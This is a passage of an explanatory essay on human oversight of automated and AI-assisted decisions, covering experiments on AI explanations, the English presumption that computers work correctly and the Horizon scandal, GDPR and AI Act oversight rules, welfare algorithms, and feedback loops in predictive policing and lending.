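Experts might benefit more from an explanation, because they can compare it with what they know. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists the same 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. The radiologists wrote their diagnoses in their own words. One group worked without AI, and each of the other three saw GPT-4 output in a different format: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

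| | Diagnosis alone | List of five | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's (first) diagnosis correct | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over no AI, in points | 5.0 | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Correct diagnoses followed | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Wrong diagnoses followed | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the explanation given with the diagnosis was correct. Only the gain from step-by-step reasons was statistically significant, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 19.2 points. The group given those reasons also did significantly better than each of the other two groups with AI.

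In the study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists did not reject more wrong diagnoses when they saw the model's step-by-step reasons than when they saw its diagnosis alone. They mainly followed more of the correct ones. There were also more correct diagnoses to follow, because asking the model to reason step by step made it slightly more accurate. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasons help doctors identify errors, which may be true in comparison with a list of five possible diagnoses. They suggest that such a list looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of other possibilities.

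The researchers tried to separate these effects. Step-by-step reasons kept their advantage in an analysis that adjusted for whether the model's diagnosis and explanation were correct. They had no significant advantage in the cases where the model was equally right or equally wrong in every format, although leaving out the other cases may have hidden a real effect. The step-by-step model was wrong in only four of the 20 cases, so the study provides very little evidence about how doctors handle its mistakes. The study makes a good case that this format helps get doctors to use sound advice, but a much weaker case that it helps them detect errors.

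### Who feels responsible

Explanations may also change how people see their own part in a decision. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000. Participants could change their answers after seeing an AI's, and about half also saw feature weights. The researchers manipulated the data so that the AI was wrong half the time, and counted how often people switched from a correct answer to a wrong one and the reverse.

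Afterwards, participants rated how transparent and how competent the AI was, and how far it was responsible for the outcome. The researchers then estimated how these attitudes related to the switches from right to wrong:

| Path from perceived transparency to wrong switches | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Direct | −0.255 |
| Through trust in the AI's competence | +0.211 |
| Through responsibility shifted to the AI | +0.217 |
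| Total | +0.173 |

Each indirect estimate is the product of two steps. For responsibility, a one-unit rise in perceived transparency was associated with a 0.664 rise in the responsibility people assigned to the AI, and each one-unit rise in responsibility was associated with an increase of 0.327, on the model's scale, in wrong switches. With trust and responsibility held constant, people who understood the AI better were more likely to resist its mistakes. But trust and responsibility also changed with perceived transparency, and their combined effect outweighed this benefit.

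This is a plausible account of why transparency can backfire, but the experiment only partly tests it. The researchers chose at random who saw the feature weights, but they could not assign trust or feelings of responsibility. As with the Greek teachers, the ratings may partly be justifications after the fact. Seeing the weights raised perceived transparency by only 0.192, so its estimated effect through all three paths was 0.192 × 0.173, or about 0.03. The raw correlation between seeing the weights and making wrong switches was 0.105, too small to rule out chance with 200 people.

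### Trust with and without reasons

Opacity lowers trust most clearly when people have no other information to judge by. In the experiment with factual questions, 28 participants wrote that they had submitted a different answer from the model's when it gave no explanation. One said the lack of an explanation made an answer "too hard to trust." They had reason to be cautious, but they weren't more cautious when the model was wrong. Without explanations or sources, people rejected about 33 percent of the correct answers and only 22 percent of the wrong ones.

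When people can inspect the evidence themselves, a missing explanation may not affect their trust. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people decided whether to use an AI's verdict on a claim or do more research. Everyone could open the two documents behind the verdict. Some also read reasons for the verdict or for the AI's uncertainty, while others saw only the verdict and a certainty score. Neither trust in the AI nor acceptance of its advice differed significantly between the groups. Those without written reasons accepted 73 percent of the correct verdicts and 36 percent of the wrong ones. Of this group, 83 percent opened all the evidence, compared with 55 to 57 percent of those with written reasons.

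The certainty score did influence people, who used 63 percent of the high-certainty verdicts and 47 percent of the low-certainty ones. Relying on the score was a mistake in this experiment, because Warren and colleagues had balanced the claims so that the AI was right equally often at both levels. It would have been reasonable if the score had been well calibrated.

Explanations that look the same for right and wrong answers raise trust without justifying it. The people who read written explanations of the science articles rated their trust in the AI that had extracted the answers at 5.4 out of 7, while those who had the full article rated it at 4.1. Both groups saw the same number of wrong answers. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), a study of step-by-step reasoning, found that people's trust depended mostly on whether they agreed with the model's answer, even when the reasoning was flawed.

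An explanation that is easy to check can still mislead if the rule behind it is wrong. An accurate explanation of how Robodebt calculated the student's debt would have left out the date she started work, because the software never used it.

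## How courts and agencies come to accept a system's output

A judge who distrusts computers may still have to accept a computer's records, because the law determines who must prove what. The burden of proof is the duty to convince the court. In an English criminal trial, the prosecution bears this burden and must make the court sure that the defendant is guilty. A presumption reduces what a party must prove, because the court treats a certain fact as true without evidence. If the presumption is rebuttable, the other side can defeat it with evidence that the fact is false.

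### The presumption that a computer was working

Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working correctly. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, reprinted in the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), kept a computer-produced document out of a trial unless the side relying on it showed two things. The first was that there were no reasonable grounds to think improper use had made the document inaccurate. The second was that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault couldn't have affected the document. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, and the courts have relied on the presumption since the repeal took effect.

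| | Section 69, until 2000 | Presumption, since 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody offers evidence about the computer | The court cannot admit the document | The court assumes the computer worked |
| Who has to act first | The side relying on the document | The side disputing it |
| Evidence of a fault emerges | The side relying on the document must show that the fault didn't affect it | The side relying on the document must prove that the computer worked |

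The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, had recommended the repeal in 1997, partly because it believed that most computer errors are either immediately obvious or caused by someone entering wrong data. It recognised that a defendant who knows nothing about a machine can hardly prove that it failed. In such cases, it expected courts to ask for very little evidence and not to convict people merely because they lacked proof they could not get. Stephen Mason, co-editor of a legal textbook on electronic evidence, thinks the Commission misunderstood the experts it cited and says the rule has not worked fairly.

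The practical case for the presumption is that most computer records are right and most defendants don't dispute them. Suppose 1,000 prosecutions rely on phone companies' call records, and only 10 defendants question the records. Prosecutors would need evidence about the computers in all 1,000 cases under section 69, but in at most 10 under the presumption. Ministers from both main parties have made this argument. In a debate reproduced on the website Parallel Parliament, Baroness Kidron quoted a Conservative minister who said in 2024 that almost all criminal cases rely on computer evidence to some extent. Later that year, a Labour minister warned that a change could cause unnecessary delays in every type of court.

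A system can deserve trust in general but very little trust in the cases that reach a court, because prosecutors select records that suggest a crime. Suppose an accounting system covers 10,000 shops. In one year, theft by the manager causes a shortfall in 50 of them, and software faults produce a false shortfall in another 50. The accounts are right for 9,950 shops, or 99.5 percent. But a prosecutor looks only at the 100 shops with a shortfall, and half of those managers are honest.

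### Horizon

Self-employed subpostmasters run most Post Office branches, and from 1999 they had to keep their accounts on Horizon, a computer system supplied by Fujitsu. Horizon recorded each transaction and calculated how much cash the branch should hold. If the branch held less, the Post Office demanded the difference from the subpostmaster. Many paid out of their savings. Others signed accounts stating that the cash was there, so that they could keep trading, and the Post Office prosecuted some of them for false accounting or theft.

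A fault that came to light in the Scottish town of Dalmellington in 2015 shows how money could appear to go missing. A subpostmaster tried to record a transfer of £8,000 in cash to a part-time branch. The screen didn't move on, so she pressed the key again. Horizon recorded four transfers, totalling £32,000, so the accounts showed £24,000 that had never existed.

In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser ruled in *Bates v Post Office (No 6: Horizon Issues)*, a case brought by more than 500 claimants, that errors in the Horizon software could have caused apparent shortfalls in branch accounts. He found that the original version of Horizon, which branches used until 2010, was not remotely robust. He also found that Fujitsu staff could change a branch's accounts from their own offices without the subpostmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had denied for years.

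A subpostmaster needed evidence of a fault to rebut the presumption. She could see only her own terminal and its printouts, which came from the system she was disputing. Fujitsu kept the records of known errors, and the Post Office decided whether to ask for them. The Post Office was also the alleged victim of the theft, the investigator and the prosecutor.

The Post Office accused Seema Misra, a subpostmaster in Surrey, of stealing about £74,000. She argued that Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, could have caused the losses. Her lawyers repeatedly asked for more information about Horizon, and her expert witness suggested ways it might have gone wrong, but without the underlying records he couldn't connect any of them to her losses. A jury convicted her in 2010, and she went to prison while pregnant. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021.

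Staff at the Post Office and Fujitsu knew about a relevant fault in Horizon before Misra's trial began. It made a branch's accounts appear to balance on the subpostmaster's screen while a discrepancy remained in the central records, and it affected about 60 branches. Notes of a 2010 meeting between staff from the two companies record a warning that news of the fault could affect court cases in which branches disputed Horizon's data. Misra's defence never heard about the fault. In 2013 a barrister advised the Post Office that its main expert witness had failed to tell courts about faults he knew of. The Post Office then largely stopped these prosecutions, but it took years to tell the people already convicted.

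The public inquiry into the scandal, chaired by Sir Wyn Williams, published the first volume of its report in July 2025. It found that some senior Post Office staff and others below them knew, or at least should have known, that the original Horizon system could make errors. Yet the Post Office maintained throughout that system's life that its data were always accurate. Parliament had already quashed the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland through an Act of 2024, an unusual step it took because so many people were still waiting for the courts to clear them.

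### How much the presumption was to blame

The presumption made these cases easier to win, but it didn't permit the Post Office to withhold its error records. Prosecutors already had a duty to disclose material that might help the defence. With those records, many subpostmasters could have met the light test that the Law Commission had in mind. When the Court of Appeal quashed Misra's conviction and 38 others, it held that the Post Office had in effect tried to reverse the burden of proof by treating a shortfall on an unreliable system as a real loss and leaving defendants to prove otherwise.

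Section 69 might not have protected the subpostmasters. In *R v Shephard* (1993), a shoplifting case, the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that the tills had been working. The witness had to be familiar with the computer but didn't have to be an expert. A court would probably have accepted a Fujitsu engineer on the same basis, and engineers did give evidence for Horizon. Lord Beamish, a long-standing campaigner on the scandal, told the House of Lords in 2026 about a Northumberland postmistress prosecuted in 1998, when section 69 was still in force. The letter clearing her had arrived that week. Her case shows that the section didn't stop every such prosecution, but not what effect it would have had at a contested trial, since many subpostmasters pleaded guilty and never tested the evidence.

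Other proposals fall between the two rules. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project on AI in criminal justice, called both section 69 and the presumption outdated, and warned that reform would need money for expertise and for training judges. In 2020 a justice minister asked the barrister Paul Marshall for recommendations. With a group of lawyers and computer scientists that included Mason, he proposed two stages. The side relying on a computer would first disclose records that a well-run organisation keeps anyway, such as its list of known bugs. It would have to prove the system reliable only if those records gave reason for doubt. This answers much of the objection about cost, because handing over an existing list costs little. It would also have given Misra's expert records to examine. But it depends on the system's owner keeping honest records and handing them over. In May 2022 the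 government said it had no plans to review the presumption.

### The call for evidence and the 2026 bill

On 21 January 2025, under a new government, the Ministry of Justice asked the public whether the presumption was still fit for purpose. It wanted any reform to cover evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of a fraud detection program, but not evidence that a device merely records, such as text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings. This would keep most routine prosecutions out of the reform. The distinction is not always clear, however, because a breathalyser also calculates its reading from a sensor's signal, and its software can be wrong.

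The call for evidence closed in April 2025, and the ministry promised to publish a summary of the responses. Ten months later, peers were still asking about the outcome. On 11 February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill to restore section 69 (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). She argued that a lone defendant cannot look inside a corporation's system, and that AI and deepfakes make the presumption more dangerous. The minister, Baroness Levitt, said the government was listening and attributed the delay to "bandwidth". Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment but asked for a solution at the bill's next stage. That same month, another minister, Lord Stockwood, spoke of work to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion" (GRIP, *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence*).

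When the Lords returned to the bill on 10 March, they discussed changing the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how courts run cases. According to Parallel Parliament's record, peers thanked Levitt for working with them but noted that this plan would leave the presumption in place. Kidron called it a "quick fix" and asked how people could dispute a computer's evidence without proper access to the system that produced it. Better procedure could help with that if it made courts order disclosure early, but a defendant who didn't know to ask would still face the presumption that the computer was right. The bill became law on 29 April 2026, according to Westminster Brief's *Victims and Courts Act 2026* (2026).

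Lord Beamish also told peers in March that the Post Office was opposing the first appeal over Capture, an accounting program that some branches used before Horizon. The defendant had died, and her elderly husband was still waiting for the outcome. The government had already agreed to compensate the Capture victims.

### A right to have a person involved

While the presumption concerns whether the machine worked, European data protection law requires a person to be involved in some decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way, as the refusal of a loan or benefit normally would.

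The right has three exceptions. An organisation may automate the decision if that is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. A law that authorises automation must contain suitable safeguards.

The European rule on "solely" automated decisions can still apply when a program recommends refusal and an employee clicks "confirm". European data protection authorities say that the employee's involvement has to be meaningful. It must come from somebody with the authority and competence to change the decision, and an organisation can't escape the rule by having staff routinely apply the program's results. That is a sensible reading, but an outsider can rarely tell how carefully an employee looked at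 a file.

The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a related problem in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay loans, and sells them to banks. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. The agency told her the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the details secret. It argued that it made no decisions, since the bank decided whether to lend. The bank couldn't explain the score because it hadn't calculated it.

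The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. On SCHUFA's reading, the woman would have had nobody to ask for the reasons, because the bank made the decision without knowing them and SCHUFA, which knew them, did not count as having made it.

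The ruling makes a bank's reliance on a score a legal question. Suppose two banks buy the same scores. The first refuses 98 of 100 applicants with low scores, and the second refuses 55 of 100 after looking at their accounts. The first bank's applicants have a much better case that the score decided the outcome, even though a bank employee signed every letter. The court gave no percentage as a threshold, however, and an applicant who sees only her own refusal can't calculate the bank's refusal rate. A high rate also doesn't prove thoughtless reliance, since a careful lender might refuse nearly all the same people.

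Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU but has since relaxed it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations can automate most significant decisions, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell the person about the decision and let them contest it and get human intervention. The Act treats a decision as solely automated when it involves no meaningful human involvement, so British courts will also have to decide what "meaningful" requires.

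### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 goes further by covering systems that only advise. Article 14 requires developers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. This category includes many systems used to decide on public benefits, creditworthiness and job applications. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output, which the article calls automation bias.

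The article is one of the few legal provisions that name a finding from experimental psychology, but it calls for awareness, and awareness alone has helped reviewers only modestly in experiments. Another article requires the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article sets a share of wrong outputs that the overseers must catch. An agency could therefore meet much of the duty on paper by training its officials and giving them an override button, even if they approved nearly every mistake.

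For some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 requires at least two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Separate checks should work better than the shared monitoring that failed in the flight simulator, because neither person can leave the job to the other. Both people could still make the same mistake if they see the system's answer first.

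These rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them because the technical standards that developers need were not ready. For uses such as benefits, credit and hiring, the new date would be December 2027 at the latest.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green's 2022 article on human oversight, which reviewed 41 policies from around the world, argues that such duties make matters worse. His first claim is empirical. The policies assume that people can spot an algorithm's mistakes and correct them, but most of the evidence suggests that they can't do so reliably. His second claim concerns what happens when a government relies on them anyway:

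1. A tool has serious flaws, such as bias or a secret method.
2. The government answers that a person makes the final decision.
3. Courts and the public accept the tool because of that assurance.
4. The person doesn't in fact correct the flaws, so the tool does its harm with official approval.
5. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the person who signed, and less of it on the agency that bought the tool or the company that built it.

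The case of Eric Loomis, in the US state of Wisconsin, shows how the third step can work. A judge who had seen his risk score from a commercial program called COMPAS sentenced him to six years in prison. The company kept its method secret, so Loomis couldn't check how it had assessed him. In 2016 the state's supreme court allowed judges to go on using such scores, partly because judges could use their own discretion in weighing them. It required that judges not treat the scores as decisive and that the reports carry written warnings about their limits.

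Green wants to move responsibility from the individual reviewer to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for a given decision. If it planned to rely on human oversight, it would also have to show evidence that people can do the job it gives them. The agency could go ahead only if the public or its representatives reviewed and approved this justification. For instance, an agency that promised careful review of benefit decisions might have to test its own officials on cases with planted errors. If they let 60 percent of those errors through, the agency could no longer offer their review as a safeguard.

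This is a better standard than merely having a person present, but institutions can fail in the same way as reviewers. The Cabinet approved Robodebt, and the Ombudsman accepted its rules after an official misled him. A review before launch also can't foresee every case, so someone with the power to act still has to read the letter from the amputee whose condition fits no box on the form.

Besides catching errors, human review under Article 22 gives people a chance to give their side, which matters to a claimant even when the program is right. The woman in the SCHUFA case got no useful answer from either company, and her legal claim to one rested on Article 22. If a government abolished requirements for human review because reviewers often fail, people in her position would lose that claim at once, and the government might never introduce a better system of institutional review.

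So Green's argument succeeds against governments that offer human review in place of evidence that a tool is sound. It doesn't show that people should lose the right to reach someone who can change a decision, and Green doesn't propose removing people from these decisions. The two sides could agree on a duty to involve a person if the agency also has to measure what that person achieves.

### The British welfare department's test

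In November 2026 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) was testing an AI model that picks out Universal Credit claims for review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. The department said that the model would only help to choose the cases and that staff would make all the decisions, which is the assurance Green criticises. Researchers warned that the model could put some claimants at a disadvantage.

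These checks, called Targeted Case Reviews, are meant to find out whether people are getting the right amount. A review may find that someone is getting too little as well as too much, according to Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review*. Using AI to select cases for review is new. In December 2024 a minister said that the department did not use algorithmic risk scores for this purpose, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit* (2024).

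An MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation and how the results differed between groups. The answer came on 22 October 2026, less than a month before the reports of the test. It was that the department doesn't use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and it included no figures (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). This would still be true if a model sent claims for checking to an official, who then decided whether to investigate.

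Since 2021 the UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used machine learning to screen requests for advances, which are loans to people waiting for their first payment of Universal Credit (UC). An employee reviews the riskiest requests and approves or refuses them. Trendall (2026) reports in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* that over three years staff refused about 7,000 requests that the model had flagged, which saved less than £5 million. That is about 2,300 refusals a year, equivalent to less than 0.2 percent of the 1.4 million advances the department paid in 2024–25.

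The department's own analysis found that the model was more likely to flag people from abroad than British nationals, but that staff refused flagged applicants from both groups at the same rate. Equal refusal rates can still leave honest foreign applicants facing more checks. Suppose the model flags 100 of 10,000 British applicants and 200 of 10,000 foreign ones, and staff refuse 30 percent of each flagged group. They clear 70 British applicants and 140 foreign ones. An honest foreign applicant is then about twice as likely as an honest British one to face a check, and may have to wait longer for money she needs at once.

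The comparison also treats the staff's decisions as correct. If staff leaned towards refusal because the model had flagged a request, their refusals would make the model look more accurate than it was. The figures on age suggest that staff didn't simply follow the model. It was more likely to flag people aged 35 and over, but staff were less likely to refuse them once it had. The staff's decisions provided evidence of a flaw once somebody compared them across thousands of cases. The department concluded that the model was underperforming and said it would retrain it.

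The department could make that comparison for age but lacked the data to make it for race or sex. Trendall quotes Amnesty International's complaint that the department may have built systems that nobody can test for discrimination. With the new model, an official may correctly find nothing wrong with a claim, but the claimant has already had to go through the review.

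## How decisions change the data and make errors grow

An error grows when one wrong decision makes the next one more wrong, which requires a feedback loop between the system's decisions and its data. Robodebt's averaging rule repeated an error without making it grow. The scheme applied the rule to more people every week, but the software would have calculated the same false debt for the same student in the first month as in the last.

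### A simple model of growth

Suppose an agency estimates every year how common fraud is in a district, and a fault in its method adds 2 percentage points to the estimate. If nothing carries over, the estimate is 2 points too high each year. But the agency may also send more inspectors to districts with high estimates and then record more fraud there. Let $g$ be the share of this year's error that carries over into next year's estimate, and $e$ the new error that the fault adds each year:

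$$\text{next error} = g \times \text{current error} + e$$

With $e = 2$, the error develops like this:

| $g$ | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 3.75 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 3.8 | 5.4 | 6.9 | 20 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | no limit |
| 1.2 | 2 | 4.4 | 7.3 | 10.7 | no limit |

If $g$ is between 0 and 1, the error settles at the level $x$ where $x = gx + e$. Solving for $x$ gives $x = e/(1-g)$, which is 4 when $e$ is 2 and $g$ is 0.5. If $g$ is 1 or more, the error keeps growing until it reaches an outside limit, such as the number of inspectors.

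The value of $g$ also determines what happens to the error after somebody repairs the fault and $e$ becomes 0. If $g$ is 0.5, an error of 4 points falls to 2 the next year and to 1 the year after. If $g$ is 1, the error stays at 4, and if $g$ is above 1, it keeps growing.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

A lender learns whether its borrowers repay, but not whether the people it refused would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. A label is the recorded outcome of a case, and the lender's own decisions select which cases get one.

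Suppose a lender approves anyone whose estimated chance of repaying is at least 90 percent. Its model estimates 80 percent for self-employed people, although 95 percent of them would repay. The lender refuses them all, collects no evidence about them, and still has an estimate of 80 percent ten years later. If the model had overestimated some other group's chance of repaying, the lender would have lent to them, lost money and corrected the estimate. Estimates that are too low therefore persist, while those that are too high tend to be corrected. In the simple model, the error about self-employed people has $g = 1$ and $e = 0$, so it lasts but doesn't grow.

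People who decide without software have the same problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates it with bail, where a judge who keeps a defendant in jail can't find out whether the defendant would have committed a crime if released.

Selective labels also make a new system hard to test. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the test data come from the decision process the new system is supposed to improve. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems* cites lending research in which tests on approved applicants gave a misleading picture of how accurate and fair a model was for all applicants.

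Lenders often estimate how rejected applicants would have done, a practice called "reject inference" that *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes. They might, for instance, give extra weight to approved applicants who resemble the rejected ones. But a lender that has never approved a self-employed person has no similar applicants to give extra weight to. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail even when the data include everything the decision-makers knew. They propose using cases on which experts consistently agree to fill in some of the missing outcomes. That could work well for obvious cases, but it would also copy any prejudice the experts share. Lenders could instead get real outcomes by approving, at random,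 a few applicants they would otherwise reject.

An agency that checks claims for fraud learns the truth mostly about the claims it suspects, because it rarely checks the ones it trusts. The results can reduce an error in its model, as they did with citizenship in the Dutch benefits model, but parents had to go through the checks first.

### An urn that sends out patrols

Predictive policing is the best-known example of an error that grows. Software forecasts where crime will occur, police patrol there, and the crimes they find are used in the next forecast. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) represents this process with an urn of coloured balls. In the model, one officer covers two areas, A and B. Red balls stand for crimes recorded in A, and black balls for those recorded in B.

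1. Each day the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back, and patrols the area of that colour.
2. If she finds a crime there, she adds another ball of the same colour.
3. If she finds nothing, the urn stays as it was.

The officer finds crimes at the true rate wherever she goes, so she has no prejudice. In the basic version, nobody records crimes in the area she didn't visit.

Suppose crime is equally common in both areas and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. If the officer finds her first crime in A, the urn then holds two red balls and one black, and her next patrol has a two in three chance of going to A. In the long run, chance determines the share of patrols that go to A, and any share between 0 and 100 percent is equally likely. Two identical cities could therefore end up with very different patrol patterns, and each city's crime records would seem to justify its own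 pattern.

Now suppose a patrol finds a crime 10 percent of the time in A and 11 percent of the time in B. Ensign and colleagues want patrols to be proportional to crime, so B should get 11/21 of them, or 52.4 percent. They prove that B's share will instead approach 100 percent.

The first few rounds are easier to follow with averages than with single draws. Suppose a police department makes 1,000 patrols a month and starts with 100 recorded crimes in each area. In the first month, 500 patrols find 50 crimes in A and 500 find 55 in B, which brings the totals to 150 and 155. In the second month, A gets 492 patrols, which find 49 crimes, and B gets 508, which find 56. The totals are then 199 and 211, so B's share of patrols rises to 51.4 percent. After five months, B's share has passed the correct 52.4 percent, and it keeps rising.

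The feedback loop continues because the number of crimes found depends on both the crime rate and the number of patrols. Area B's total is higher partly because it has more crime and partly because the department sent more officers there in response to earlier totals. The department treats the whole difference as evidence of more crime.

The proof shows where the patrols end up but not how soon they get there. That depends heavily on how long the department keeps its records. The table shows B's share of patrols, again using averages:

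| After | All records kept | Only last month's records used |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 51% | 52% |
| 12 months | 54% | 76% |
| 24 months | 56% | 91% |
| 48 months | 57% | 99% |

If the department uses all its past records, each month's finds soon make little difference to the total, and B's share would take billions of years to reach 90 percent. If it uses only last month's records, the odds in favour of B multiply by 1.1 every month. The logarithm of the odds then grows by the same amount each month, as in the simple model with $g = 1$. So the famous case of 10 and 11 percent is alarming only if the software discards old records quickly. When Ensign and colleagues simulated PredPol, a commercial system, it used records from the previous 180 days.

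### Correcting for the number of patrols

Ensign and colleagues propose correcting this by giving less weight to crimes found in areas that get more patrols. After finding a crime, the officer draws a second ball and records the crime only if its colour differs from the first. If B gets 90 percent of patrols, she leaves out about 90 percent of the crimes she finds in B and 10 percent of those she finds in A.

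Of 1,000 patrols, the 900 in B find 99 crimes and the 100 in A find 10. The officer keeps about 9.9 of the finds in B and 9 of those in A. That ratio of 11 to 10 matches the true crime rates, even though B had nine times as many patrols. The department could also keep every find and divide by the number of patrols in each area, which gives 99/900 = 11 percent and 10/100 = 10 percent. When the researchers applied the correction to PredPol's input, without changing the software, its forecasts were still noisy but moved around the correct split.

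Residents also report crimes, whether or not an officer is nearby. Ensign and colleagues added such reports to their urn model, using estimates of drug use in Oakland, California. The busiest area had about 3.69 incidents a day and the second busiest had 2.82, so the busiest should get 56.7 percent of the patrols split between them. When the model counted only crimes that police found, it sent nearly all patrols to the busiest area. When it gave residents' reports and police finds equal weight, the error was much smaller. By the researchers' formula, the busiest area's share should then settle at about 60 percent.

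This correction assumes that residents report crimes at the true rate everywhere. If people in one area distrust the police and rarely call them, the reports are biased too, and the correction may fail. The urn model also leaves out deterrence. Patrols that prevent crime would find less of it, which would weaken the feedback loop.

### Oakland on a computer and Los Angeles on the street

Ensign and colleagues built on an earlier simulation in Kristian Lum and William Isaac's *To predict and serve?* (2016), which compared Oakland's police records of drug crime with estimates of drug use from a national health survey. Drug use appeared fairly even across the city, but two poor, largely non-white areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest.

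They then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. The algorithm would have sent extra patrols mostly to places already overrepresented in the records, and Black residents would have experienced them at about twice the rate of white residents. At this stage the simulation repeated an existing bias without increasing it.

To study how errors grow, Lum and Isaac assumed that police would find 20 percent more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to the data for later days. The gap between the predicted crime rates in targeted and untargeted areas then widened. The simulation shows what would happen if police found more crime because they were there, but it didn't test the 20 percent figure. HRDAG, a human rights research group that published Lum's comments on the study, makes clear in *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias*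 that Oakland's police had not used the algorithm in this way.

Critics objected that PredPol doesn't forecast drug crime. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replies that drugs were a useful test because the health survey measures drug use independently of the police. She says the argument applies to any police data that miss some areas more than others. This is true of the bias already in the data, but how fast that bias grows depends on the type of crime, because police find drug possession mainly by looking for it, while burglary victims usually call them.

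Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) analysed a trial with real officers in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*. Between 2011 and 2013, officers in three divisions of the Los Angeles police received daily maps with 20 small target areas. An algorithm picked the areas on randomly chosen days and a human analyst picked them on the others, but the officers didn't know which. The forecasts covered burglary, car theft and theft from cars, and were based on reported crimes rather than arrests.

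The ethnic mix of the people arrested did not differ significantly between days when police used the algorithm's areas and days when they used the analysts'. Police made about twice as many arrests in the algorithm's areas, but those areas also had more crime. Arrests per crime were about the same in two divisions and lower with the algorithm in the third. Brantingham and Mohler had helped write the paper that presented the algorithm, so they were not neutral, but the random assignment makes the comparison with human analysts fair.

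The trial is weaker evidence about whether errors grow. The algorithm and the analyst took turns in the same divisions, so neither had a separate history of patrols and records in which an error could build up. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that both could also have been equally biased. They warn that the result may not hold for arrests or for crimes that police have more discretion to pursue, the cases where the urn model predicts the most trouble.

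### Predictions that change what they predict

In the urn model, patrols change which crimes get recorded. A prediction can also change what people do. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is supposed to predict. If a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default, it charges a higher interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely.

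Some predictions make themselves wrong. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) gives the example of a traffic app that predicts an empty road. Drivers then switch to that road and fill it.

Developers usually respond to changed data by retraining the model. Suppose 6 percent of a bank's borrowers would default at the normal interest rate, and each percentage point of predicted risk raises the interest rate enough to add 0.4 points to the actual default rate. The bank starts by predicting 6 percent and observes 6 + 0.4 × 6 = 8.4 percent. It retrains, predicts 8.4 and observes about 9.4. After a few more rounds it predicts 10 percent, and 10 percent default. The formula from the simple model gives the same figure, 6/(1 − 0.4) = 10.

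Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, because retraining on the data it produces would leave it unchanged. They prove that retraining leads to a single stable model if the data don't react too strongly. In a simplified form, with $k$ the number of retrainings:

$$\text{distance from the stable model} \le \left(\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\right)^k \times \text{starting distance}$$

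Here $\varepsilon$ measures how much the data change when the model changes, $\beta$ measures how strongly a change in the data affects the fitted model, and $\gamma$ measures how sharply the model's error rises as it moves away from the best fit. If $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is below 1, the distance shrinks with every round. In the loan example this ratio is 0.4, so the distance falls from 4 points to 1.6 and then to 0.64.

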